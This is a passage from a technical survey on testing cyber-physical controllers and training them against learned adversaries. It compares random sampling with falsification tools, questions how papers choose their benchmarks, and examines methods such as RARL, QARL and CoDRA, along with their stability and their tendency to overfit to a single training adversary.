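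At a reference of 2, this widens the tolerance from 0.065 to 0.085. Random sampling needed an average of 38.6 simulations to find the first violation of NN, which implies a failure rate of about 2.6 percent. For NN-beta, it found no violations in 15,000 simulations, which puts the rate below 0.02 percent with 95 percent confidence. The slightly more lenient criterion therefore reduced the same controller's failure rate by a factor of more than 100. FReaK needed only about 15 times as many simulations for NN-beta as for NN.

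CC5 is the only requirement on which random sampling needed fewer simulations than the best competition tool, with an average of 28.5 against 31.4. The difference is too small to mean much. The number of random tests needed to find a first failure has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so an average over ten runs is uncertain by about 9 simulations. The best tool's search seems to have gained nothing over random sampling on this requirement.

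On AT1, by contrast, random sampling found no violations in 15,000 simulations, while the language model found one on its first attempt in every run. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe the input as ten numbers, of which seven set the throttle at evenly spaced times over 50 seconds and three set the brake. Even with full throttle and no braking, the car reaches only 120.2 within 20 seconds, so a violation requires holding the throttle almost at its limit throughout. Ten uniform draws almost never produce such an input, but a language model can guess it immediately from the meanings of "throttle" and "brake".

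A better random tester can do this too. Kötz and colleagues start their own method with corners-random, which picks one of the two extreme values at random for each number. Full throttle and no braking during the first 20 seconds require the right extreme at four throttle points and two brake points, so at least one corners-random test in $2^6 = 64$ violates AT1. About 190 tests would then give a 95 percent chance of finding the violation. As with the held push, the uniform baseline in the competition is a weak version of random testing, and a method could beat it by trying extreme values, without any learning.

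The language model succeeded in only one of ten runs on NN. Its lower cap of 100 simulations explains little of this, because at a failure rate of 2.6 percent, random sampling would find a violation within 100 simulations in about 93 percent of runs.

None of the competition tools trains an opponent that watches the system and reacts to it, so their results aren't direct evidence about trained adversaries. The tools are either optimisers or programs that fit a simplified model of the system and search that. FReaK fits a linear model and solves for the input that comes closest to a violation. ForeSee and Ψ-TaLiRo use tree search and Bayesian optimisation.

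*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) describes FlexiFal, another of the tools, which is fairly close to random testing. The version that competed in 2025 runs random simulations and fits a decision tree that predicts the score from the input. It then runs more random simulations within the range of inputs for which the tree predicts the lowest scores. If these simulations produce too few violations, it refits the tree and tries again.

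*Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) also compared uniform random sampling with an optimiser, CMA-ES, which repeatedly samples around the best candidates so far. Both methods searched for changes in a system's conditions that would make it violate a requirement. Random sampling often found more violations, but CMA-ES found violations that needed smaller changes. When violations were very rare, random sampling sometimes found none while CMA-ES still found some.

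### How papers choose their benchmarks

Random sampling does well on many benchmarks. It looks poor in many papers partly because authors leave those benchmarks out.

Peltomäki and Porres state that they drop any benchmark on which uniform random search finds a violation in more than half of 50 runs, with 75 tests per run. This rule removed nine of the 2023 competition's benchmarks, including CC5. It amounts to a cutoff failure rate of about 0.9 percent, at which 75 random tests have an even chance of finding a violation. The Lunar Lander controller in the MDPFuzz replication had a failure rate of 0.5 percent, so it would have been hard enough to keep.

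Applying the same cutoff to the 2025 table makes random sampling look much less effective, although the individual results stay the same. A failure rate above 0.9 percent corresponds to an average of fewer than about 108 random simulations before the first violation. Ten of the 21 requirements meet that condition, and dropping them leaves 11. Random sampling succeeded in every run on 12 of the original 21 requirements, or 57 percent, but on only 2 of the remaining 11, or 18 percent.

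Excluding easy benchmarks is sensible because they do little to separate one good tool from another. Peltomäki and Porres say that they excluded them for brevity. The exclusion also makes sense for OGAN because it begins every run in their main comparison with 75 uniform random tests, so it would usually have succeeded on an excluded benchmark before either of its networks had proposed a test. Including those benchmarks would have raised OGAN's score without testing what is new about it.

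The choice does no harm when the aim is to find the best tool for hard problems. But it is misleading to use the same results to argue that random testing is inadequate in general, because problems were included only if random testing was inadequate on them. A tester with a new controller doesn't know in advance which side of the cutoff it falls on, and running 75 random tests is an easy way to get an idea.

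Peltomäki and Porres also dropped two hard benchmarks, which at most one competition tool could falsify, on the grounds that there was nothing to compare. They mention that OGAN failed on both. One was SC, the steam condenser with a neural-network controller. Leaving out hard benchmarks hides failures of the learned method, just as leaving out easy ones hides successes of random testing.

Researchers can also adjust a benchmark until random search does poorly. In a simplified lane-keeping task in the WOGAN paper, a test fails if the car strays too far from the road, and Peltomäki and Porres set that distance at 4.40 specifically to make the task difficult for random search. Random search found a failure in fewer than 20 percent of its 300-test runs, which implies that fewer than about 1 in 1,300 random tests fail. As with the magnet controller, a small change in the failure criterion can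 determine whether random testing looks adequate.

How easily random search violates a requirement can also depend on the input signals. AT51 and AT54, which concern a car's gear changes, were among the nine requirements that Peltomäki and Porres dropped because random search violated them so often within 75 tests. Their input signals stayed constant for five seconds at a time. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tabulate 2025 results from a part of the competition that lets participants choose the form of the signals. There, random sampling violated AT51 in one run out of ten and AT54 in three, with up to 1,500 simulations per run.

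## How a controller and its adversary are trained together

Most researchers who train an adversary want a more robust controller, so they train the two together. The idea comes from control theory.

### Worst-case control

By 2000, control engineers had spent about twenty years studying how to keep a controller working when the model used to design it is wrong. In their approach, H-infinity control, they treat every error in the model as an outside disturbance and design the controller for the worst one. Morimoto and Doya (2000) explain in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* that designing for ordinary random noise isn't enough, because the disturbances that a wrong model produces can be strongly correlated. If a real pendulum is heavier than the modelled one, for example, the model's predictions are wrong in much the same way at every step.

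The theory rates a controller by its gain. Let $w_t$ be the disturbance and $z_t$ the error that the controller should keep small. The gain is the largest value of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t z_t^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}}$$

that any disturbance can produce. For the earlier pushing example, $x_{t+1} = 0.95\,x_t + w_t$ with $x$ as the error, the gain is 20, and a steady push approaches it if it lasts long enough. The overcorrecting version has the same gain, which a push that switches direction at every step approaches.

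The small-gain theorem guarantees that a system with gain $\gamma$ stays stable under any modelling error that feeds back less than $1/\gamma$ of $z$ as a disturbance. With a gain of 20, the limit is 5 percent. At that limit, $w_t = 0.05\,x_t$ raises the coefficient from 0.95 to exactly 1, and $x$ stops shrinking.

Designing a controller with a low gain amounts to playing a game. The controller chooses its actions to minimise, and an imaginary opponent chooses $w$ to maximise,

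$$V = \int_0^\infty \left(z^2 - \gamma^2 w^2\right) dt.$$

The opponent's reward increases with the error and decreases with the force it uses, which is weighted by $\gamma^2$. If the controller starts from rest and can keep $V$ at or below zero against every disturbance, the controller's gain is at most $\gamma$. No controller can do this if $\gamma$ is too small.

Morimoto and Doya replaced the imaginary opponent with a learned one. Their method, the actor-disturber-critic, trains three functions at once. The critic predicts the total future reward, the actor sets the control force, and the disturber sets the disturbance. The actor and disturber both add small random variations to their outputs. When an episode goes better than the critic predicted, training shifts the actor's output towards its latest variation and the disturber's output away from its own.

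On a pendulum near its upright position, where the equations are almost linear, the learned actor and disturber came close to the theoretical H-infinity solution. Morimoto and Doya then trained a controller to swing up a pendulum weighing 1 kilogram. It still succeeded when they raised the weight to 3 kilograms and the friction coefficient from 0.01 to 0.3, while a controller trained with standard reinforcement learning failed. However, the more robust controller needed more swings than the standard one on the original pendulum.

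### The alternating algorithm

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, or RARL, is the 2017 method with which Pinto and colleagues brought this game to neural networks and simulated robots. They dropped the price on force and limited its size instead. At every step, protagonist and adversary both see the state $s_t$ and act at the same moment, with actions $a^1_t$ and $a^2_t$. The protagonist receives the reward $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$, which makes the game zero-sum. With $\mu$ for the protagonist's rule and $\nu$ for the adversary's, the aim is

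$$\max_\mu \min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)\right].$$

Solving such a game exactly is far too expensive for a robot with many joints, so RARL alternates:

1. Give both networks random starting parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run a batch of episodes in which both act, update the protagonist to increase its reward, and repeat this a set number of times.
3. Freeze the protagonist. Run new batches and update the adversary to decrease the same reward.
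4. Go back to step 2, and after the last round return the final pair.

The adversary has to keep learning because a protagonist trained against a fixed opponent can overfit to that opponent's pushes. Training the adversary takes extra episodes, which make up half the total if the two phases are equally long. Pinto and colleagues ran RARL and their baseline for the same number of iterations, 100 on the inverted pendulum and 500 on the other tasks. But a RARL iteration also includes the adversary's episodes, so the two methods may not have used equal amounts of simulation.

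Engineers still use the scheme. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies the same alternation to small unmanned aircraft. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) goes back to the H-infinity version of the game to control a quadrotor.

### What RARL achieved in 2017

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated tasks against a baseline that used the same learning algorithm without an adversary. For each task, they trained 50 policies per method from different random seeds. The table gives the average reward of each method's best policy with no disturbance.

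| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Numbers it chooses per step | Baseline | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | centre of the pole | 2 | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | torso and both feet | 6 | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer | centre of the body | 3 | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper (one-legged) | foot | 2 | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2d (two-legged) | both feet | 4 | 5418 | 5854 |

RARL's best policy was 7 percent better on HalfCheetah and 8 percent better on Walker2d, and about 1 percent worse on Swimmer and Hopper. The pendulum was easy enough for both methods to reach the maximum.

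The average over all 50 runs is more informative than the best run. On average, RARL scored higher on every task except the pendulum, and its runs on Hopper also varied much less. Training with an adversary therefore seems to have made a good result more likely, even on tasks where it didn't improve the best one. RARL policies also performed better when Pinto and colleagues changed the robots' masses and the friction after training.

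The learned pushes made physical sense. On the pendulum, the adversary increased an existing tilt and pushed a moving cart in the direction it was already going. On Hopper, it pushed horizontally against the motion while the robot was in the air. When the foot touched the ground, the adversary pushed to counteract gravity and reduce friction.

These results all measure how robust the protagonist was after training. Pinto and colleagues did not count how many failures the adversary found per episode, or compare it with a random search for failures. They also did not train a protagonist against random forces, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from the adversary's learning and how much from training under any disturbance. Later work has mostly measured the same thing. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*,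 for example, tracks the protagonist's return under changed masses and frictions every five training iterations.

### When the adversary learns faster

RARL is very sensitive to how much force the adversary is allowed to apply. RARL reduces to ordinary training if that force is zero, and Pinto and colleagues found that learning becomes unstable when it is very large.

Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, attribute the instability to the adversary having an easier task than the protagonist. Balancing a double pendulum, which has a second pole hinged to the top of the first, takes a long series of correct actions, but a single well-placed push can topple it. The adversary therefore tends to become competent first. If it then ends every episode early, the protagonist gets a low reward whatever it does and has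 little to learn from.

They tested this by training RARL with different limits on the adversary's force, from 1.3 to 5.8. They then tried 100 combinations of masses for two body parts and counted those in which the controller failed less than 2 percent of the time. On the single and double pendulums, the count collapsed once the limit passed a certain point. The limit made no significant difference on HalfCheetah, a much more stable robot, and results on Hopper went up and down.

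RARL was clearly useful at a suitable force limit. The next table shows the same count for four training methods, averaged over seven seeds. The "random masses" method uses no adversary and changes the robot's masses at random before each batch of episodes. The last method adds a penalty, derived from H-infinity theory, that discourages both agents from updates that destabilise the system.

| Training method | Single pendulum | Double pendulum | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
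|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 59.2 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 14.6 |
| Random masses | 78.0 | 33.3 | 84.3 | 22.0 |
| RARL | 72.8 | 40.6 | 82.5 | 20.4 |
| RARL with stability penalty | 77.1 | 44.1 | 87.3 | 38.4 |

Plain RARL beat undisturbed training on all four tasks, but random masses did slightly better than RARL on three of them. On the double pendulum, random masses backfired, probably because some combinations made the pendulum top-heavy and too hard to learn on. The comparison gave random masses an advantage, because Zhai and colleagues drew them from the same range they used for testing. It still shows that random variation can compete with a trained adversary during training when someone knows what to vary.

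### A runaway in one dimension

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, show that alternation can go wrong even in a system with one variable and exact gradients. Left alone, $x$ grows by a factor of 2.7 at every step. The controller and the adversary each apply a force proportional to $x$, with strengths $k$ and $l$, so that

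$$x_{t+1} = (2.7 - 0.45\,k + 0.15\,l)\,x_t.$$

Each step adds $(1 + k^2 - 2.07\,l^2)\,x_t^2$ to a total that the controller minimises and the adversary maximises. As in H-infinity control, the $-2.07\,l^2$ term penalises the adversary for the force it uses.

Suppose the controller starts at $k = 4.6$ and the adversary at $l = 0$. The factor is then 0.63, so $x$ shrinks quickly and the controller looks fine. Now freeze it and train the adversary. Starting from $x = 1$, the total cost is

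$$\frac{22.16 - 2.07\,l^2}{1 - (0.63 + 0.15\,l)^2}.$$

This rises from 37 at $l = 0$ to 103 at $l = 2$, and grows without limit as $l$ approaches 2.47, where the factor reaches 1 and $x$ no longer shrinks. The adversary has no best strategy, and training it makes the system unstable.

A stronger controller doesn't necessarily solve the problem. At $k = 6.6$, the adversary has a best reply, $l = -2.56$, and $x$ still shrinks under that reply. But if the adversary is then frozen while the controller trains, the controller can lower its cost by keeping $x$ large, because the penalty on the adversary's force, about $13.6\,x^2$ at every step, is subtracted from the controller's cost. The controller's total cost turns negative when $k$ falls below about 3.55 and tends to minus infinity as $k$ approaches 2.92, where $x$ again stops shrinking.

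The second runaway doesn't carry over to RARL, because it depends on a credit for the adversary's force, which RARL doesn't give. A cap on the force would also prevent the first runaway, because with $k = 4.6$ and a force of at most 1, the adversary could never push $x$ from zero past about 0.41. But the motor on a real or simulated cart has a limit too. Once the pole leans further than the cart can correct, it will fall, so even a capped adversary can end every episode if the cap is too high.

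### When training does converge

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a different schedule works for linear systems with quadratic costs. The adversary trains until it finds its best reply to the current controller before the controller takes each small step. The controller converges to the game's equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of steps the controller has taken.

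The proof requires the starting controller's gain, measured from the adversary's force to the controller's cost and scaled by the penalty on that force, to be below 1. Stability without disturbances isn't enough. In the example, the gain is about 1.33 for $k = 4.6$ and 0.95 for $k = 6.6$, so only the second controller left the adversary with a best reply. Starting from $k = 4.6$, Zhang and colleagues first adjusted the controller to bring its gain below 1. Even simple alternation, with one step each, then converged quickly. Morimoto and Doya had taken a similar precaution by starting their linear experiment from a controller designed to be stable.

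*Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* (2021) studies convergence in the linear-quadratic case differently, using an equivalence between games against an adversary and learning that avoids risk.

Taking turns also helps in simpler games. In one such game, one player chooses $x$ to minimise $xy$, the other chooses $y$ to maximise it, and the equilibrium is at zero. If both update simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, their distance from zero grows by half a percent per round, or about 145-fold in 1,000 rounds. If they take turns, they circle zero at a roughly constant distance, and the average of their positions approaches it. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and Das Gupta, 2025) proves that for games of this general type with an interior equilibrium, the error of the average shrinks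 like $1/T$ after $T$ rounds. With simultaneous updates, it appears to shrink only like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

However, RARL returns the last controller rather than an average over training. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) proves that the last version converges in expectation for a class of games with a hidden convex structure. Neural networks that control robots generally lack this structure, so these proofs explain why alternation can work but don't guarantee that it will.

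### Adjusting the adversary's strength

Most remedies try to keep the adversary strong enough for the controller to learn from but weak enough to beat. *Curriculum-Based Adversarial Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Quad-Copter Landing* (2026) describes a simple version for a drone landing at sea. Without limits, an adversary that controls the wind tends towards impossible gales or no wind at all, and the drone learns nothing from either. The training program therefore targets a 30 percent win rate for the adversary. After each batch of episodes, it raises the turbulence by 5 percent if the adversary won less than 20 percent of them, and lowers it by 5 percent if the adversary won more than 40 percent. Fixed minimum and maximum levels keep the wind physically plausible.

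Increasing disturbances on a fixed schedule is riskier than adjusting them to the controller's results. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) considers a controller that faces disturbances with probability $q$. Each increase in $q$ can lower performance by up to $L\,|q_{n+1} - q_n|$, where $L$ measures how sensitive the task is to changes in $q$, while learning raises performance by $\Delta J_n$. If $q$ rises at a constant rate while learning slows, the loss can exceed the gain.

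These methods limit the adversary to help the protagonist, which makes sense in training but not in testing. If a training program weakens the adversary whenever it wins too often, the adversary's success rate depends more on the program's target than on the controller.

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, address a different side effect, which is that controllers become too cautious. A helicopter controller trained for physically impossible conditions will fly worse in real ones. They train a group of adversaries and have the protagonist maximise its average reward against the worst $k$ of them, so that no single extreme opponent dominates. Using a group also makes training less likely to get stuck with one adversary that has learned only a mediocre attack.

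### From random pushes to deliberate ones

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, vary how well the adversary chooses its pushes instead of how hard it pushes. Their method, QARL, adds two terms to the usual objective. The protagonist maximises, and the adversary minimises,

$$J + \beta H_{\text{pro}} - \alpha H_{\text{adv}}.$$

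Here $J$ is the protagonist's discounted reward, and $H_{\text{pro}}$ and $H_{\text{adv}}$ are the entropies of the two agents' actions, which measure how random those actions are. The adversary's temperature $\alpha$ sets how much weight the adversary gives to randomness. At equilibrium, the adversary picks each push $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(-J(a)/\alpha)$, where $J(a)$ is the protagonist's reward after that push.

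Suppose the adversary can choose between two pushes, and one reduces the protagonist's reward by 1 unit more than the other. At $\alpha = 10$, the adversary picks the more harmful push 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance. At $\alpha = 1$ it does so 73 percent of the time, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ almost always. Training thus begins with nearly random disturbances and ends with a fully trained adversary.

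QARL lowers the temperature according to the protagonist's progress. It draws $\alpha$ from a probability distribution $p_\omega$ and moves that distribution towards a target $p^*$ concentrated near zero. At each update it solves

$$\min_\omega D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\omega \,\|\, p^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{p_\omega}[J] \ge \xi, \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\omega \,\|\, p_{\omega'}) \le \epsilon,$$

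where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are and $\omega'$ stands for the previous settings. The first constraint keeps the protagonist's expected reward above a threshold $\xi$, and the second prevents sudden jumps.

Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with other methods on 15 simulated control tasks, using ten seeds and deliberately strong forces. The results below are average changes relative to a controller trained without an adversary. Performance was measured in a final test against an adversary, and robustness was measured in tests with altered properties such as mass and friction.

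| Method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Force limit rising on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force limit rising with the protagonist's progress | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Training with a gradual increase in the adversary's force performed worse than plain RARL, even when the schedule followed the protagonist's progress, so QARL's advantage can't come just from starting gently. One possible reason is that a random adversary exposes the protagonist to varied, full-strength pushes from the beginning, while a weak but deliberate one keeps repeating the same small push.

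RARL did especially badly when a cart-pole controller had to swing the pole up and received a reward only near the goal, because the adversary could easily keep the controller from reaching it. In another test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind at it. The robot settled on a poor strategy when trained with RARL. With QARL, it learned to anchor one leg on the ground and move with the others, and it withstood wind four times as strong as in training.

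*Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Alvarez, Reddi and D'Eramo, 2025) used the same approach to train a simulated four-legged robot to avoid a moving obstacle. The robot scored 0.39 on the paper's robustness measure, compared with 0.13 for RARL and zero for robots trained with a stationary or randomly moving obstacle. The test included a highly trained adversarial obstacle, which favours robots that had trained against one, so the result is weaker evidence against random training than the scores suggest. The paper also gives the scores as percentages, and if that is correct, even the best robot almost always failed.

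### Making the adversary pay for force

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, return to the H-infinity idea that force should have a price. In their method, CoDRA, the adversary maximises a ratio,

$$J = \frac{J_1}{J_2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k c_{k+1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k \|w_k\|^2\right]},$$

where $c$ is the controller's cost at each step, $w$ is the adversary's force, and $\gamma$ is now a discount factor slightly below 1. The controller minimises the same ratio. Taking the logarithm gives the adversary the gradient

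$$\frac{\nabla J_1}{J_1} - \frac{\nabla J_2}{J_2}.$$

A harder push therefore helps the adversary only if it raises the cost by a larger percentage than it raises the squared force. In the linear pushing example, with $x^2$ as the cost, doubling every push doubles $x$ and quadruples both sums, so the ratio stays the same. The adversary can raise the ratio only by choosing a more effective pattern of pushes.

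An adversary could make the bare ratio enormous by hardly pushing at all, because a pendulum that starts slightly off balance has a nonzero control cost even when nothing pushes it. In the actual update, Lee and Lee add 1 to both denominators to keep them away from zero, which also stops the adversary from earning unlimited reward by doing nothing.

The CoDRA experiments used a single and a double pendulum, with 20 seeds per method. The adversary could apply a sideways force of up to 2.5 on the single pendulum and 5 on the double pendulum. The tests replaced the adversary with a constant force or a change in the masses.

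On the single pendulum without any force, CoDRA did worse than RARL and ordinary training, with an average cost of 1.91 against 0.59 and 0.61. Under a constant force of 6, it came third of the six methods in the main comparison, behind the same two. It did better than both in the hardest combination of masses, but training with random masses was better still.

On the double pendulum, CoDRA had the lowest cost at every force:

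| Constant force | CoDRA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

At a force of 4, the pendulum fell in 8 percent of episodes with CoDRA and in at least 54 percent with each of the five main competing methods. At a force of 6, more than the adversary could apply in training, the pendulum fell in 78 percent of episodes with CoDRA, and CoDRA's advantage over RARL was only marginally significant.

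Lee and Lee suggest that CoDRA helps most where an unrestrained adversary does the most damage. On the double pendulum, a fall ends the episode with a penalty, while on the single pendulum the episode continues and the controller can recover. This explanation is plausible, but two tasks are little evidence for it. CoDRA also differed from RARL in both its objective and its training schedule. RARL's agents took turns learning in blocks of ten episodes, so its controller learned in only about half of them, whereas CoDRA trained both agents throughout.

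The "random forces" entries are for a controller trained while a random force, redrawn at every step, acts on the pendulum. Pinto and colleagues didn't have this baseline. On the double pendulum, this controller beat RARL at constant forces from 0 to 2 and for eight of nine mass combinations, so training with random forces worked better than training against an unrestrained adversary in most of these tests. CoDRA was better than both at constant forces up to 4, but its average lead over random forces across the mass combinations was too small to distinguish from chance.

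Training with random forces did badly on the single pendulum, with a cost of 41.0 under a constant force of 6, compared with 34.1 for CoDRA. But Lee and Lee drew the random forces for both pendulums from the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 3. As a result, about 40 percent of the draws on the single pendulum were stronger than anything the learned adversary could apply, compared with about 10 percent on the double pendulum.

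Because the random force changed at every step, much of it would also have cancelled out, like the independent pushes in the earlier example. Lee and Lee then tested with a constant force. They did not include a baseline with a random force held for a whole episode, which would have matched that test more closely and been harder to beat.

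## Does a controller that withstands its training partner withstand a new adversary?

A controller that withstands its training partner often fails against a new adversary. During joint training, the controller learns from each failure its partner causes, so by the end the partner may find very few while other weaknesses remain. The final score against the partner is also hard to interpret. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) point out that a high score may only mean that the adversary is weak, and a low score may only mean that the controller is weak. They therefore chose their training settings by testing the controllers on robots with altered mass and friction.

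### A game with two moves

Suppose a controller guards either its left or its right side, and an adversary pushes from the left or the right. Both choose at the same time, and a push from the unguarded side causes a failure. They take turns training, as in RARL, and each trains long enough to find its best reply to the other's current choice.

| Turn | Who learns | Controller guards | Adversary pushes from | Result |
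|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nobody | left | left | holds |
| 1 | adversary | left | right | fails |
| 2 | controller | right | right | holds |
| 3 | adversary | right | left | fails |
| 4 | controller | left | left | holds |

Turn 4 restores the starting position, so the cycle repeats until training stops. Each adversary always defeats the controller it trained against, but it has only one attack. If training stops after the controller's turn, its training partner never makes it fail, but a new adversary soon finds the unguarded side. Random testing would find it too, since the chance that ten random pushes all miss it is only about one in a thousand. If training stops after the adversary's turn, as it does in RARL, the last adversary wins every time, but one more turn of training for the controller would make that adversary harmless.

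No pair of fixed choices is stable, because whoever is losing can switch. The only stable outcome is for both to make a new random choice in each episode, with equal odds. If the controller guarded the left 70 percent of the time, an adversary that always pushed from the right would succeed in 70 percent of episodes. At 50 percent, the controller fails half the time whatever the adversary does.

Vinitsky and colleagues think this explains why a single adversary can be a poor training partner. Their example is a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean into it and may become unstable when the wind stops. A typical learned adversary outputs one force with some random spread around it. If the spread is small, the robot can still lean, and if it is large, the gusts cancel on average,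 so in both cases the robot doesn't learn to expect a strong, steady wind that could come from either side.

### The same cycle in the pushing example

The earlier pushing example can go round in the same way. Let the controller set the coefficient $c$ anywhere between −0.95 and 0.95 in

$$x_{t+1} = c\,x_t + w_t,$$

with pushes of at most 0.1 and failure when $x$ leaves the range from −1 to 1. At $c = 0.95$, the adversary learns to push $x$ further in the direction it has already deviated, and every episode fails.

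The controller now trains against that adversary, which is held fixed, to reduce its average deviation. Under the adversary's rule, $x$ settles at a distance of $0.1/(1-c)$ from zero. This distance is 0.1 for $c = 0$ but only 0.051 for $c = -0.95$, so the controller does best by overcorrecting as much as it can. Each push then cancels most of the overcorrection, and the old adversary steadies the system. A new adversary would learn the opposite rule, pushing against the current deviation, and cause a failure at step 14. Training the controller against this second adversary returns $c$ to 0.95, where the first adversary succeeds again.

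A robust controller was available all along. For any $c$ between −0.9 and 0.9, no permitted sequence of pushes can cause a failure, because $x$ can't go beyond $0.1/(1-|c|)$. Alternating best replies never settle there, but training against both adversaries equally often would. The average of their two steady deviations is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.1}{1-c} + \frac{0.1}{1+c}\right) = \frac{0.1}{1-c^2},$$

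which is smallest at $c = 0$. A controller can exploit the habits of one adversary, but here the habits of the two are opposite.

### Swapping adversaries between training runs

Vinitsky and colleagues tested whether real training runs overfit like this. Their adversary alters the controller's motor commands by up to a quarter of the controller's own maximum. They trained controllers from different random seeds, then tested each one against the adversaries from the other runs. Controllers trained with one adversary scored well against it but very badly against an adversary from any other seed. When training used three adversaries and picked one at random for each episode, the controllers generally withstood adversaries from other runs.

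The three adversaries might simply have been weaker. To check, Vinitsky and colleagues also measured average reward on robots with unfamiliar combinations of friction, where no adversary acted:

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random mass and friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant (four-legged) | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

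Training against three adversaries worked much better than training against one on Hopper and slightly better on the other two robots. On Hopper, performance improved with up to three adversaries and then roughly declined, possibly because total training was fixed and each adversary got a smaller share. Training with random mass and friction did best on Hopper and Ant but worst on HalfCheetah, where the controller had specialised in low friction at the expense of its average performance.

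Swapping adversaries between controllers takes little compute because the adversaries are already trained. But none of them has trained against the controller it is testing, so a failure is stronger evidence of a weakness than a pass is of robustness.

### Fresh adversaries against frozen controllers

A fresh adversary is a more demanding test. If $J(\mu, \nu)$ is the reward that controller $\mu$ earns against adversary $\nu$, then

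$$\min_\nu J(\mu, \nu) \le J(\mu, \nu_{\text{partner}}).$$

A controller's score against its training partner is only an upper limit on its worst-case score. A new adversary that finds a better attack lowers that limit, but the worst-case score may be lower still.

Pinto and colleagues tested this in the original RARL paper. They froze RARL controllers from many training runs and trained a new adversary against them, then did the same with controllers that had trained without an adversary. The RARL controllers earned more reward, which Pinto and colleagues attribute to their training against similar adversaries. Joint training therefore helped, but the paper doesn't report how much worse the RARL controllers did against a new adversary than against their own training partners.

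In *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) trained a new adversary against each frozen controller for 200 episodes, in five independent runs. On the inverted pendulum, one of the methods they tested, the group method RAP of Vinitsky and colleagues, learned to keep the pole up against its training adversaries but failed against the new one.

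Only RH-UCRL, the method Curi and colleagues propose, produced a controller that passed the final test on this task. It learns a model of the system and tracks where the model is uncertain. The adversary then trains on the most pessimistic version of the model that still fits the data, which encourages it to try attacks whose effects are not yet known. A variant without this pessimism also kept the pole up in training but failed the final test. The comparison with RAP is less clear because RAP had only 1,000 training episodes. That was more than RH-UCRL's 200, but Curi and colleagues attribute the poor results of RARL and RAP to those methods' need for more data.

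In another experiment, the adversary set the mass of the pendulum instead of pushing it. In the variant without pessimism, the adversary quickly chose a small mass and never changed it. The controller learned to handle that mass but performed poorly with others.

Dong and colleagues compared three conditions: no disturbance, random noise added to the controller's actions, and an adversary trained against the frozen controller. They repeated the adversary's training with ten random seeds. Both group methods in the table used ten adversaries. The scores are normalised rewards.

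| Robot and disturbance | No adversary in training | One (RARL) | Group, all used equally (RAP) | Group, worst three used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, none | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Hopper, random noise | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Hopper, fresh adversary | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah, none | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| HalfCheetah, random noise | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
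| HalfCheetah, fresh adversary | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d, none | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Walker2d, random noise | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Walker2d, fresh adversary | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

The RARL controller on HalfCheetah looks robust under random noise, scoring 0.76, but it scores 0.19 against a new adversary, barely better than a controller trained without an adversary. On Walker2d, training with one adversary gave no protection. The gap between the noise and adversary scores doesn't cleanly measure what the adversary's learning adds, because the noise altered the motor commands while the adversary pushed on the robot's body.

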